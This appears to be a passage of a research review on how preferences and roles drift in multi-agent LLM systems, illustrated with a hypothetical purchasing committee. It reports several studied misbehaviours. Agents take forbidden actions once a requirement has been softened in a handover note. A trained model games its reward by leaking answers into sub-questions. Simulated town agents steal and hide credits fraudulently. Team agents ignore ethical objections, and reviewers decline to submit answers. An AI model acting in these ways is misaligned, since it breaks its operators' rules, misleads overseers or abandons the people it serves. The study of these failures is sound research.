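A short note passes on few of the predecessor's habits, but it also loses knowledge. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured the loss in 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one game, an agent had to work out from four lamps how to set two dials before pressing a button. Each game's complete rules fitted into 300 characters, and agents that received them nearly always did well.

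A single agent played each game eight times and kept its whole history. It was compared with a chain of eight agents that played once each, with each agent passing a note of up to 300 characters to the next. The starting situation changed every time, so a useful note had to state rules rather than list moves. Scores ran from 0 to 5. Liu defines handoff loss as the single agent's average score over games five to eight minus the chain's average over the same games.

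All six models did worse in the chain than as a single agent, by 0.26 to 0.67 points. This loss was 19% to 48% of the single agent's gain over an agent with no information. The eighth agent in a chain typically did about as well as a single agent on its fourth attempt.

Liu then separated the possible causes. GPT-6.1 Sol had these average scores on the ten games where its loss was largest:

| What the next player had | What the writer of the note had read | Score |
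|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one game | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The full record of all earlier games | 3.47 |
| The full record | No note | 4.29 |
| Its own history, as the same agent | No note | 4.24 |

Replacing the agent made no difference when its successor received the full record. Most of the loss came from agents writing each note from the previous one. Access to the record recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra, as the paper's abstract reports, but only 40% for GPT-5.6 Terra. These percentages come from each model's worst games, and that selection may exaggerate the benefit. Across all 56 games, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points it had lost, or about 61%.

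The notes behaved much like the turnover model with corrections. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a correct fact stayed in the next note 89% of the time, and a missing fact appeared in the next note 14% of the time. If we ignore the few facts that were wrong, the formula $c/(c+e)$ gives a long-run share of correct facts of 0.14/(0.14 + 0.11), or 56%. The actual share levelled off at about 50%.

Liu measured knowledge of rules, not preferences, but the committee's ranking of suppliers depends on similar knowledge. Suppose supplier A delivers late only when the factory orders after Wednesday. If a new instance takes over as agent 1 every week, each instance sees one delivery and writes "A was late" or "A was on time". No instance sees the pattern, so none can pass it on, and the committee may reject A for a problem the factory could avoid by ordering by Wednesday.

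Asking for better notes helped little. A 300-character ledger of confirmed, rejected and open claims scored 1.57, slightly below the ordinary note. Allowing 1,500 characters raised the ordinary note's score to 3.83, probably because the writer could include observations it didn't yet understand. The better remedy is to store the full record and give it to whoever writes the next note.

### Requirements that become remarks

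A note can also record a fact but omit what the next agent should do about it. Suppose the committee must not order from B until B's safety certificate arrives. If the note records only that the certificate is "still outstanding", a new chair may know about the problem and still order from B.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested this in 1,296 simulated office tasks with six model configurations. In every task, a reviewer had correctly identified an unmet requirement, such as a missing approval. A model then rewrote the finding as a note for another agent, which chose an action without seeing the full policy. The researchers assessed the note and the action separately. They called a requirement deactivated if the note no longer presented it as an active condition and showed signs of weakening it, such as calling it a caveat or leaving out what to do instead.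 They called an action forbidden if the original policy ruled it out.

| How the handover treated the requirement | Deactivated | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Stated it directly | 0% | 0% |
| Left the missing approval for the next agent to resolve | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarised it through several simulated steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Repeatedly described the risk as low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
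| Summarised it but kept the structured fields | 27.8% | 0% |

These results don't estimate how often ordinary handovers fail. The researchers designed the rewriting conditions to put requirements at risk, and simulated the whole series of summaries in a single model response. They also told the agent that chose the action to trust the note and not to treat caveats as reasons to stop, which must have increased the number of forbidden actions.

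The repairs are more informative because the researchers replayed the same 64 notes with different changes. Without repairs, agents took the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. Adding the stop order, the unmet condition, the person who could resolve it and a safe alternative reduced this rate to zero. Telling the agent to check for authorisation reduced the rate to 1.6%, although 95.3% of the notes were still deactivated.

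That last result matters when instances keep changing. A committee can buy correctly for months while its chair checks for authorisation, then break the rule as soon as an instance that doesn't check becomes chair. An audit of past orders alone would not find the damaged note.

### Transcripts, summaries and structured notes

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) compared ways of handing over unfinished programming work. They interrupted an agent at 181 points across 75 tasks and gave its partly edited files to a successor. Some successors got only the files and the original task. Others also got the full transcript, a free-form summary, or structured notes with fixed fields such as changed files, test results and remaining uncertainty. The researchers counted a task as solved if the final code passed the official tests, and measured effort as the median number of agent events (model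 actions and tool results).

| Successor | Files only | Transcript | Summary | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4%, 99 events | 52.5%, 41 | 51.4%, 53 | 50.8%, 55 |
| Gemma | 42.5%, 49 events | 49.2%, 21 | 44.2%, 33 | 43.6%, 39 |
| Devstral | 34.3%, 175 events | 49.2%, 73 | 43.6%, 123 | 44.8%, 125 |

Successors given transcripts had the highest solved rates and needed the fewest events. Structured notes had no clear advantage over free-form summaries, and only Devstral's gains from either kind of note were statistically significant. But the typical first prompt with a transcript was about 87,000 characters long, compared with 10,000 for either kind of note. The solved rates also include 61 handovers where the code already worked and the successor only had to avoid breaking it.

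These successors had a clear goal and could test their work. KC and Budathoki also told them to treat the handed-over text as historical evidence and verify it, whereas Sun and colleagues told theirs to trust the note. The full transcript was the best handover format for these successors, but in the stock market a transcript spread the drift. A useful experiment would present the same drifted transcript either as the agent's own history or as another agent's work that may contain errors.

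The safest arrangement for the purchasing committee is probably for a new instance to get the goal and firm requirements directly from the operator, along with a short note on current work and access to the full record.

### A new version under the old name

Better notes can't prevent changes that come from the model itself. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, compared the June 2023, November 2023 and January 2024 releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each release rated how harmful certain claims could be to particular groups, answering as a man, as a woman or without a persona.

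Some opinions changed a lot. Between the first and last releases, ratings of claims about illegal immigration rose by 1.82 points without a persona and by 0.39 for the male persona, but fell by 1.05 for the female persona. On claims about LGBTQ issues, the male persona's ratings rose by 1.86 points in one update and fell by 1.07 in the next. Even ratings of harmless statements such as "A circle is round" changed by about half a point without a persona. Other ratings hardly changed, including the female persona's ratings of claims about abortion after the first update.

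The study used old models and measured the opinions of single models rather than choices by a group. But the results show that a version change can affect agents differently depending on their roles. On the purchasing committee, an update might make the quality agent stricter and the supply agent more lenient, even if both use the same model.

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 questions to each of 106 models. They used the answers to profile each model on ten kinds of value, such as tradition, achievement and self-direction, and compared these profiles with those of about 95,000 people. Advanced models clustered much more tightly than the human population did. Replacing one with another might therefore have little effect, though models with similar overall profiles can still differ in important ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 matched different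 human types, although they come from the same developer. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 matched the same type, but that doesn't rule out large changes on particular questions, like those Neumann and colleagues found. The profiles also come from survey answers, which can be a poor guide to choices.

If an operator updates every agent at once, the new agents have no established majority to copy, and the group's preference may be lost. The operator can reduce this risk by first giving the old and new versions the same saved decisions, with identical wording, and then upgrading one agent at a time. Upgrading gradually won't preserve the old preference if every upgraded agent rejects it, but it gives the operator time to notice before the upgraded agents form a majority.

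### Copying the agents that survive

In the cases so far, newcomers copied their predecessors or the majority, but in a market they may copy whoever is making money. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) created populations of 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, its replacement received instructions reworded from those of one of the five most profitable survivors.

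Agents in the markets all earned the same amount for submitting an answer. One market fined them for wrong answers, while another charged them for each token they wrote. A neutral version had no payments and replaced two random agents per round with reworded copies of other random agents. The researchers ran each version ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
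|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Nobody told the agents about the payments, and they had no memory of earlier rounds, so they couldn't have adapted deliberately. The charge per token removed agents whose instructions encouraged long reasoning, and accuracy fell because the model usually needs that reasoning to get the answer right. In eight of the ten runs with this charge, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

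Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral version, so rewording may also consistently shift accuracy in one direction. The rise wasn't statistically significant, but ten runs are too few to dismiss a change that large. Without this comparison, the researchers could have attributed the whole improvement in the market with fines to selection.

The agents made no joint decisions and didn't talk to each other, so the experiment measures a population's behaviour, not a collective preference. Still, a similar process could change the purchasing committee. Suppose the operator replaces the instances that use the most tokens with copies of those that use the fewest. Agents that use tokens to look up delivery records will gradually disappear, and the committee may end up choosing by list price. This would be drift, because the operator authorised the replacements and the budget but not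 the new preference.

### An arbitrary norm in the laboratory

In human groups too, newcomers' own leanings can wear away what they inherit. In 1961, Jacobs and Campbell published an experiment on an illusion in which a still point of light in a dark room appears to move. Planted participants gave exaggerated estimates of the movement, and the real participants at first went along with them. The experimenters then gradually replaced the plants, and later the earlier participants, with new people.

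*Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* describes six conditions. Two established the natural norm by having participants make estimates without plants, either alone or in groups of three. The other four began with one to three plants in groups of two to four people. Estimates fell sharply towards the natural norm in all four. The exaggeration still outlasted the plants by several generations, so newcomers were learning from the group, but each also brought their own impression of the light.

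The turnover model leaves out this steady pull in one direction. It matters most for judgments of degree, which can shift slightly at every replacement. Suppose nobody has written down that a late delivery costs €60, so successive instances in agent 1's seat have to estimate it. Each gives 80% weight to its predecessor's figure and 20% to its own impression that delays cost nothing. The estimate falls to €48, €38, €31 and then €25. At the original prices and delivery rates, A is cheaper than B only if a late delivery costs more than about €27. The committee therefore buys from A under the first three successors and switches to B under the fourth, although the estimate has fallen at every replacement.

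Passing information along can also create norms. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, people passed stories about imaginary creatures through four generations. The original stories described only dangers, such as purple berries that were poisonous to one group, but norms could emerge as people retold them. Similarly, in a committee, a warning that B was late during a strike could turn into a rule against buying from B.

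Unlike Jacobs and Campbell's participants, who had no way to measure the light, the committee can look up the €60 if the operator keeps it in the charter. To prevent the gradual decline, each new instance must use that figure without averaging it with its own impression.

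## What happens when agents change roles?

A role gives an agent certain powers, such as setting the agenda, and instructions about what to look after. Passing a power such as the chair's deciding vote to another agent can change the group's choice even if no member's ranking of the options changes. New instructions can also change how the agent that receives them chooses.

### The rotating chair

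The purchasing committee's agents still rank the suppliers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, so majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This is called a majority cycle.

Suppose the chair loses its deciding vote but sets the agenda. The committee first votes between two suppliers, then between the winner and the third. The supplier that enters last always wins, because the only one that could have beaten it has already lost. Each chair therefore saves its favourite for last:

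| Chair | First vote | Second vote | Order goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | B beats C | A beats B | A |
| Agent 2 | C beats A | B beats C | B |
| Agent 3 | A beats B | C beats A | C |

If the chair rotates every month, the orders go to A in January, B in February, C in March and A again in April. An observer who compared January with March would report a change of preference, but one who compared January with April would not. If the observer also recorded who held the chair, they could predict every order. A scheduled rotation isn't a lasting change because it keeps returning to its starting point. A permanent transfer of the chair to agent 3, however, would count as drift under this reference's strict definition.

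This agenda works because the agents vote sincerely at each step. Suppose instead that agent 3 chairs and the agents look ahead. They know that C would beat A in the second vote but lose to B. The first vote is therefore really a choice between C and B, and B wins because agents 1 and 2 both prefer it. But agent 3 can adapt by putting A last. The first vote, between B and C, then decides whether A or C gets the order, and agents 2 and 3 vote for C.

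*Agenda-manipulation in ranking* traces the study of agenda manipulation to Duncan Black in 1958 and Robin Farquharson in 1969. A chair has more power if it can change the agenda between votes. In an example from *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), voters who think ahead limit what the chair can get from an agenda fixed in advance, but a chair that chooses each proposal after seeing the previous vote can steer them to a different policy.

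With these pairwise votes, rotating the chair makes no difference if one supplier beats both of the others. Rotation can matter under other procedures. Under the successive procedure, for example, a committee considers options one at a time and stops at the first that a majority accepts. According to *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015), when voters are sincere, an option that would beat every other head to head is guaranteed to win only if it is one of the last two in the order.

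Agents can also change roles by accident. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a common programming pattern that assigns roles from a list in whatever order the agents start. The researchers instead fixed each position's role in advance so that they could count reassignments. GPTSwarm, a method that optimises the connections between agents, had shuffled the roles in 13 of 38 test settings without changing the number of agents or connections. On the purchasing committee, a restart that loaded agent 3 first could make it chair without anyone deciding that it should be.

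### The same cases under different chairs

A chair's behavior can matter as much as its powers. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) used seven agents to simulate a spine surgery department, with 20 published cases of a compressed spinal cord in the neck. They generated the case reports and risk assessments once and reused them word for word in every run. They changed only the instructions for the deputy chair and the chair, which made the final decision.

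A chair with no assigned personality chose to operate immediately in 57% of runs, compared with 93% for an autocratic chair and 2% for an avoidant one. Surgery remained the plan in 88–100% of decisions, so the personality mostly affected the timing. On ten of the cases, replacing the model behind the chair and deputy changed the rate of immediate surgery by only 3 to 20 percentage points.

Some of this is the chairs following instructions, which told the autocratic chair to decide quickly and the avoidant one to prefer not operating. Bai and colleagues therefore also wrote versions that described only character traits and didn't mention treatment or procedure. These versions produced 57% of the autocratic effect and 76% of the avoidant one.

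The experiment is one of the few that measure the group's own decision, but it also shows that consistency can be misleading. A chair without a personality made the same decision in all three runs of a case half the time. With an autocratic or avoidant personality, that rose to 85–90%. But a chair that chose immediate surgery at random 93% of the time would make the same decision in all three runs about 80% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, did not rise. Similarly, a purchasing committee whose chair nearly always picks A will look very stable, even if it ignores the delivery record.

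### Preferences that depend on the task

The same model can also weigh the same outcomes differently depending on the task it is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models. Each model chose between two options as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no surrounding task.

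In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly affected its choices in 37% of comparisons between tasks. Rewording the prompt had a significant effect in 10% of the corresponding tests, and changing the temperature in 5%.

The other experiment covered 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented, sums of money and changes to AI systems. The overall ranking was much the same in every context, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The researchers also fitted a numerical value to each outcome and calculated how much of one outcome the model would trade for another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest.

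That figure compares the two most extreme contexts, and chance variation widens the gap between extremes. Two contexts typically differed by a factor of about 1.55. Exchange rates also become unstable when the model values an outcome at close to zero, which may explain why some pairs shifted by a factor of more than 30.

A shift of this size could still change an order. The purchasing committee's agent 1 normally counts a late delivery as costing €60. If a new role reduced that by a factor of 2.47, to about €24, agent 1 would estimate the total cost of a batch at €101.20 from A and €100.90 from B. It would then vote for B, though it still ranked every late delivery below a punctual one.

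Trhlik and colleagues tested single models on writing tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how much a move from critic to chair would matter. It also can't distinguish a change in what the model values from a change in what it thinks the reader wants. For the committee's orders, that distinction matters only if later instructions or news would affect the two kinds of change differently.

### Agents that slip out of their roles

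An agent's role can also change in practice while its instructions stay the same. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied conversations in which one agent bought a hotel room, a car or industrial supplies from another. Each agent had its own goal and private information. They used the term "echoing" for cases where an agent abandoned its role and adopted its partner's language or aims. For example, an agent booking a room might start proposing packages as if it worked for the hotel.

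Across more than 2,500 conversations, including some medical consultations, echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the setting. Echoing typically began after seven or more turns and affected buyers more often than sellers. Models that reasoned before answering echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for the others, and more reasoning effort made almost no difference. Telling the buyer it wasn't responsible for the seller's success reduced echoing but didn't eliminate it. Requiring structured replies at certain points lowered the rate to 9%.

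The researchers looked for echoing only in conversations that ended in a completed transaction, about 93% of the total, so an operator who counted completed deals would miss the problem. The echoing rates depend on GPT-4o's judgment, which agreed with human reviewers 91% of the time on a sample of 150 conversations. They also cover changes in language, and an agent can sound like a hotel clerk while still choosing the room its client wanted. The two sides had separate goals, so the experiment doesn't measure a collective preference. But if agent 3 negotiates with supplier C's sales agent and returns to the committee repeating C's arguments, its next vote may no longer reflect security of supply.

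Some models slip more often than others. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its identity in nine of ten runs, while GPT-4o mini never did. In five of those nine runs, Gemini changed only from the second task onwards. Gemini 2.5 Flash also echoed frequently in all of Shekkizhar and colleagues' buying and selling tests.

Discussion within a team can also weaken roles. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* gave agents three roles in a healthcare planning exercise, and at first all 12 measures of role difference were clearly positive. After the agents exchanged numerical scores, only three were still clearly positive and six had reversed. After they exchanged arguments, one was still clearly positive and three had reversed. The role descriptions were the same in every round.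 In the purchasing committee, such a change could break the majority cycle and make the orders more stable, but only because no agent was still defending quality or security of supply.

### When better results hide a lost role

Training can produce a more permanent change because it alters the model's weights. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) call this role drift in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* They trained two systems by rewarding correct final answers, regardless of which agent had done the work.

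In one system, a larger model had to split a question into smaller ones for a much weaker model to answer. Training raised accuracy by 31 percentage points. But the share of smaller questions that already contained the answer rose from 14% to 60%, so the weaker model more often only had to copy it. In the other system, a model had to answer from a document. Its accuracy also rose with training, but it relied more on its own memory. When the researchers replaced the document with one that implied the opposite answer, the model followed the new document 86% of the time before training and 54% afterwards.

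To limit such changes, Cao and colleagues measured how the role's instructions affected each possible next token $v$:

$$u(v) = \log p(v \mid \text{role instructions}) - \log p(v \mid \text{neutral instructions})$$

They penalised changes in this effect during training, except for shifts that were the same for every token. With the penalty, the share of questions containing the answer stayed at about 14%, but the first system's accuracy rose by only 5.7 points. On average across three training runs, 86% of the original gain disappeared.

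Role drift may not explain all of the missing gain, because the penalty may also have blocked legitimate learning. The strongest penalty tested gave higher accuracy than the intermediate ones while further reducing the number of answers in the questions. The researchers had also deliberately chosen a very weak second model, which increased the incentive to take over its work.

The formula can be adapted to check whether a role still affects an agent's votes. Suppose agent 2 votes for A and B equally often under neutral instructions but votes for B 80% of the time as the quality agent. The role shifts the log-odds of B by $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. If the agent later votes for B only 60% of the time in that role, and still 50% under neutral instructions, the shift has fallen to 0.41. The role has lost most of its effect even though its description is unchanged. The committee might then choose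 cheaper parts more often, which would lower its costs at least until those parts start to fail.

### One agent or an organisation

A larger change is to divide one agent's job among many. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model on 12 tasks. In ten tasks, based on cases in which US regulators had acted against a company, an AI consultancy had to write a business proposal. In the other two, a software team had to build a news recommender or a system for deciding which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis.

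The researchers scored business results and adherence to a behaviour specification separately. For the consultancy, a model graded the proposals against principles from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. For the software, the adherence score depended on how much misinformation the recommender promoted or how many sepsis cases the system missed. Teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 did better on business goals in both settings but adhered less closely to the specification. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in two of the three kinds of task:

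| Task | How far teams scored below single agents on adherence (0–1 scale), Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| News recommender | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |

Refusals explain only part of the Opus 4.1 gap in the consultancy. Single agents refused more often, which earned them perfect adherence scores, but about 78% of the gap remained when the researchers excluded refusals. Human raters who assessed 74 proposals also found the teams' proposals less ethical. The GPT models showed no general gap, although single agents did better in some scenarios when the researchers graded them against OpenAI's specification.

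Shen and colleagues attribute the gap first to how the teams divided up the work. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed without considering them. Poor coordination then kept the concerns from affecting the result. In the consultancy, some agents ignored emails that raised objections and stopped writing to the agents that had sent them. In the software team, reviewers approved work that conflicted with their own. This explanation fits the transcripts, but they can't show how much of the gap each problem caused. Adding reviews alone did not close the gap.

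The experiment compares different structures rather than following one group over time, so a lower score for teams isn't evidence of preference drift. But the experiment does suggest what might happen if an operator reorganised a running system. Suppose the purchasing committee splits agent 1's job between an agent that compares list prices and another that records late deliveries. If the second agent's reports don't reach the first, the committee may switch to B even though both agents do their jobs correctly.

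### Fixed or self-chosen roles

Some researchers would drop assigned roles. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared several ways of organising agents. In the most successful, the agents worked in a fixed order, and each chose its own role after seeing what the earlier ones had produced. With 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, this method scored 0.875 for quality, 14% higher than the 0.767 scored when a coordinator assigned the roles. In a smaller test with another model, the same method scored 44% higher than a system in which all the agents chose their roles at the same time.

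These comparisons don't isolate the effect of choosing a role, because the agents that worked in order could read finished work, while those under the coordinator worked in parallel. Dochkina attributes much of the advantage to this extra information. The difference was much smaller in a more direct comparison of free and fixed roles. Free choice raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 3.5% and lowered that of GLM-5, a weaker model in these tests, by 9.6%. The tasks were synthetic, and language models judged the results.

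Self-chosen roles may also be hard to track. Eight agents used 5,006 different role names in the experiments. If the purchasing committee invented new roles every week, an operator would struggle to tell whether agent 2's preference for quality had changed or it had just stopped acting as the quality agent. Removing the labels wouldn't make the agents interchangeable. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026), seven different models in a group conversation behaved in measurably different ways even without assigned roles.

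*ATC* (Maliha, Pramanik and Jha, 2026) takes the opposite approach and enforces roles. Its system gives each agent a contract listing what it must and must not do. Software checks every message before the other agents see it, and a model rewrites any that oversteps the sender's role. On simulated business tasks, a mixed team of 12 agents succeeded 76.4% of the time with these checks, compared with 66.8% for the best alternative. In a stress test that sent a correct result through an agent with no authority to act on it, the success rates were 68.4% and 55.2%.

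The checks also greatly reduced scores on the researchers' own measure of role drift, but that is weak evidence because the system rewrites messages to lower those scores. Maliha and colleagues acknowledge that contracts are harder to write when responsibilities overlap or change. A strict contract could stop agent 2 from warning about a late delivery because deliveries are agent 3's job.

It helps to distinguish the work an agent does from the powers it has. *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) studied teams in which a planner, an executor and a reviewer solved mathematics and science problems. The reviewer decided when to submit an answer to an evaluator that knew the solution and could give hints. Removing the role instructions largely ended the division of labour but did not make first answers less accurate. With one model, Gemma 4, teams without roles later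 corrected 61% of their failed attempts at mathematics problems, compared with 22% for teams with roles, whose reviewers often declined to submit an answer.

The researchers then kept the role instructions but submitted an answer in every round, whatever the reviewer decided. On a smaller set of problems, the correction rate rose from 20% to 61%. This was a single exploratory run, and frequent submissions help most when the evaluator is reliable and free to use. Still, it shows that the power to approve submissions can greatly affect results even when no agent's instructions change.

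For the purchasing committee, it is probably best to let the agents decide who researches what, while the operator fixes who votes, who sets the agenda and who can approve purchases. This leaves the agents some room for initiative without letting a change in research duties affect who controls purchases. If the agents work in sequence, the operator should also record or randomise the order in which they speak, because the first speaker may influence the rest.

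### Changing roles midway

None of these experiments takes one running group, reassigns its roles and measures its preferences before and after. A few come close:

- *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult* (2026) gave agents 40 questions on which to build up memory, then changed which agents held the evidence. It compared groups that kept their memory with groups that started afresh, but measured the accuracy of their answers.
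- *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) told a small model partway through that agents had changed teams. In all five tests, the model's internal activity matched the new teams, but the study did not test whether any choices changed.
- One of Maliha and colleagues' stress tests revised an earlier decision and checked whether agents respected the new division of labour. It measured task success.

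A direct test could follow 40 purchasing committees for ten weeks, then move the chair in half of them. The researcher would put the same choices to copies of every committee just before the change, just after it and ten weeks later. If $p$ is the rate at which the committees choose A, the effect of the reassignment is

$$(p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}})_{\text{reassigned}} - (p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}})_{\text{unchanged}}$$

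Subtracting the change in the other committees removes drift that would have happened anyway.

The researcher could also separate the effect of the chair's powers from changes in the agents' own votes. At each test, every agent would vote on all three pairs of suppliers, and a program would calculate which supplier would win under the old chair's agenda and under the new chair's. Suppose the reassigned committees choose A in 90% of trials before the change and 20% afterwards, while the others stay at 90%. If A would still have won 70% of trials with the new votes under the old agenda, the changed votes account for 20 points of the fall and the new agenda for the other 50. The split can differ if the calculation changes the agenda before the votes, so both orders are worth calculating.

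Finally, the old chair should take over again, as in the reversal test for shared memory. If A's rate immediately returns to 90%, the new preference depended on who held the role.

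## What have long runs with many agents shown?

In a working system, contexts fill up, records change and agents influence each other, all at once. Several research groups have let these influences act together by leaving simulated societies of agents to run. They recorded which agents survived, what the agents did or what the agents said about their values. None directly measured a collective preference over time, so inferring preference drift from any of these records requires further argument.

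### Five towns over 15 days

The longest of these runs took place in Emergence World, where agents live in simulated towns and can change the rules by vote. Emergence AI both developed the platform and ran the study. Akkil and colleagues set up five towns with the same ten roles, rules, tools and starting resources. In each of four towns, all ten agents used the same model, with a different model for each town. The fifth town used a mixture of the four models. Agents died if they ran out of energy, and to recharge they needed credits, which they could earn, ask for or steal. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but agents could still commit all three.

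| Town | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Votes | New articles in the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | None | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | Rose steadily throughout | Moderate number, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | Highest participation, approval near 55% | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | None (all dead within four days) | Rose quickly until the end | A few proposals, high approval | 0 |
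| GPT-5-mini | None | Very few | No votes | 0 |

Whether agents survived was a poor indicator of how they behaved. The Gemini agents all survived despite committing crimes throughout the run, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed very few crimes and all died. An agent that fails to recharge may have the same preferences as one that succeeds.

Votes are closer to preferences, because their result was a joint choice. But the Claude town's votes reveal little about what it preferred. On average, fewer than six agents voted on each proposal, and they nearly always voted in favour, although their instructions told them not to vote for everything. They may have agreed with each other or just been reluctant to vote against a neighbour. Separate yes-or-no votes also don't show which of two popular proposals the town preferred. The count of new articles has a similar weakness, because a town that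 adopted a tax in the first week and a contradictory one in the second would score higher than a town that kept its original rule.

The researchers' eleven indicators also include friendships, inequality and how many buildings the agents visited. They describe how a society functions, and the researchers did not design them to measure preferences. Even the measures of conduct gave conflicting results. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed cases of fraud (18), in which an agent begged for credits while hiding the ones it had. The Grok town had only four, but it lasted no more than four days, so the daily rates were similar.

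Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and report that the general outcome was consistent, but the published figures come from one representative run per town. They also suggest that the first week could predict how a town will end up, which is plausible but can't be tested with five reported runs, one of which ended on the fourth day. Putting the same proposals to saved copies of each town from day 3 and day 12 would show whether the town's joint choices had changed.

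### Profiles that agents rewrite

Agents in Emergence World could also write down core beliefs that were supposed to override everything else in their context, but none of the eleven indicators tracked these records. Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *MICROVERSE*, made a similar record their main measurement. Their 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, live in a desert and die if they run out of water. Each begins with a profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. The software keeps one copy of the profile fixed and lets the agent edit another:

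1. The agent gives each new memory an importance score from 1 to 10.
2. When the scores add up to a set threshold, the model sees both profiles and some important memories, and decides whether to revise the editable profile.
3. The software saves the editable profile at regular intervals, whether or not the agent has changed it.
4. After the run, a program compares the moral boundaries in the two profiles. It treats nearly identical wording as the same boundary and counts everything else as an addition or a removal.

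The first experiment had nine runs of up to 300 turns, with three levels of water loss. The agents added 111 moral boundaries, 27 of them about self-deception, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." This was the largest category of additions, but the researchers chose the categories after reading the results. The software had also shown each agent two descriptions of itself and asked whether it had changed, which may encourage additions of this kind.

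Counting additions can also overstate moral improvement. In one run, the seven agents with ruthless characters gained nine boundaries overall, but a net of only one that protected others.

Ng and colleagues had predicted that scarcity would weaken the agents' boundaries. In the three runs they report in most detail, nine of 25 agents changed their boundaries when water loss was lowest, compared with four at each of the higher levels. But agents that die early have no chance to revise their boundaries, so this doesn't show that scarcity makes values more stable. Hale, a water trader, died before reflecting in six of the nine runs, and revised his profile five times in another. A study of purchasing committees would have the same problem if it examined only those the operator hadn't shut down for performing badly.

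The second experiment varied the reflection threshold in runs of 40 turns. Of the 25 agents, five revised their profiles at a threshold of 40, two at 80 and one at 150. Each threshold was tested in only one run, but the pattern fits the explanation that a higher threshold simply gives agents fewer opportunities to revise. Operators who count profile changes should therefore also count how often the software prompts agents to make them.

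Ng and colleagues stress that an edited profile isn't evidence that an agent's behaviour or underlying values have changed. The desert doesn't enforce the boundaries, so an agent can promise not to steal and then steal. To count the edits as changes of preference, a researcher would have to show that agents acted differently afterwards.

### Few members drift, but the mix changes

A population's values can differ greatly from what its designers intended even if few agents' values change during the run. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) based 1,238 agents on respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Each agent's instructions described its background and its position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression"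 values.

The agents met in pairs to discuss topics such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age. After each conversation, the software added a summary to each agent's memory, including any effect on its values. An AI judge then rated the values each agent had expressed. On the strict measure, an agent counted as faithful only if it clearly leaned in its assigned direction.

| Model | Faithful in the first two conversations | Drifted later | Final share with traditional and survival values (10.3% assigned) |
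|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 37.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 39.2% |

The drift figures can be small even though the changes in the last column are large because the two have different starting points. Atif and colleagues measured drift from the agents' first two conversations, but measured the change in the population from the values they had assigned. With Gemma, the share of agents in the traditional and survival group rose by 29 percentage points while only 6.4% of agents drifted. Most of the distortion must therefore have been present from the first conversations. Moderate agents were especially hard to create. The researchers assigned 19.8% of agents a middle position on both scales, but the judge placed only 6.6–13.0% there at the end.

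The drift figures are probably too low because the researchers compared each agent's first two conversations with its entire history, including those two. The average agent had only about six conversations, so a change near the end would have had a limited effect on the overall rating.

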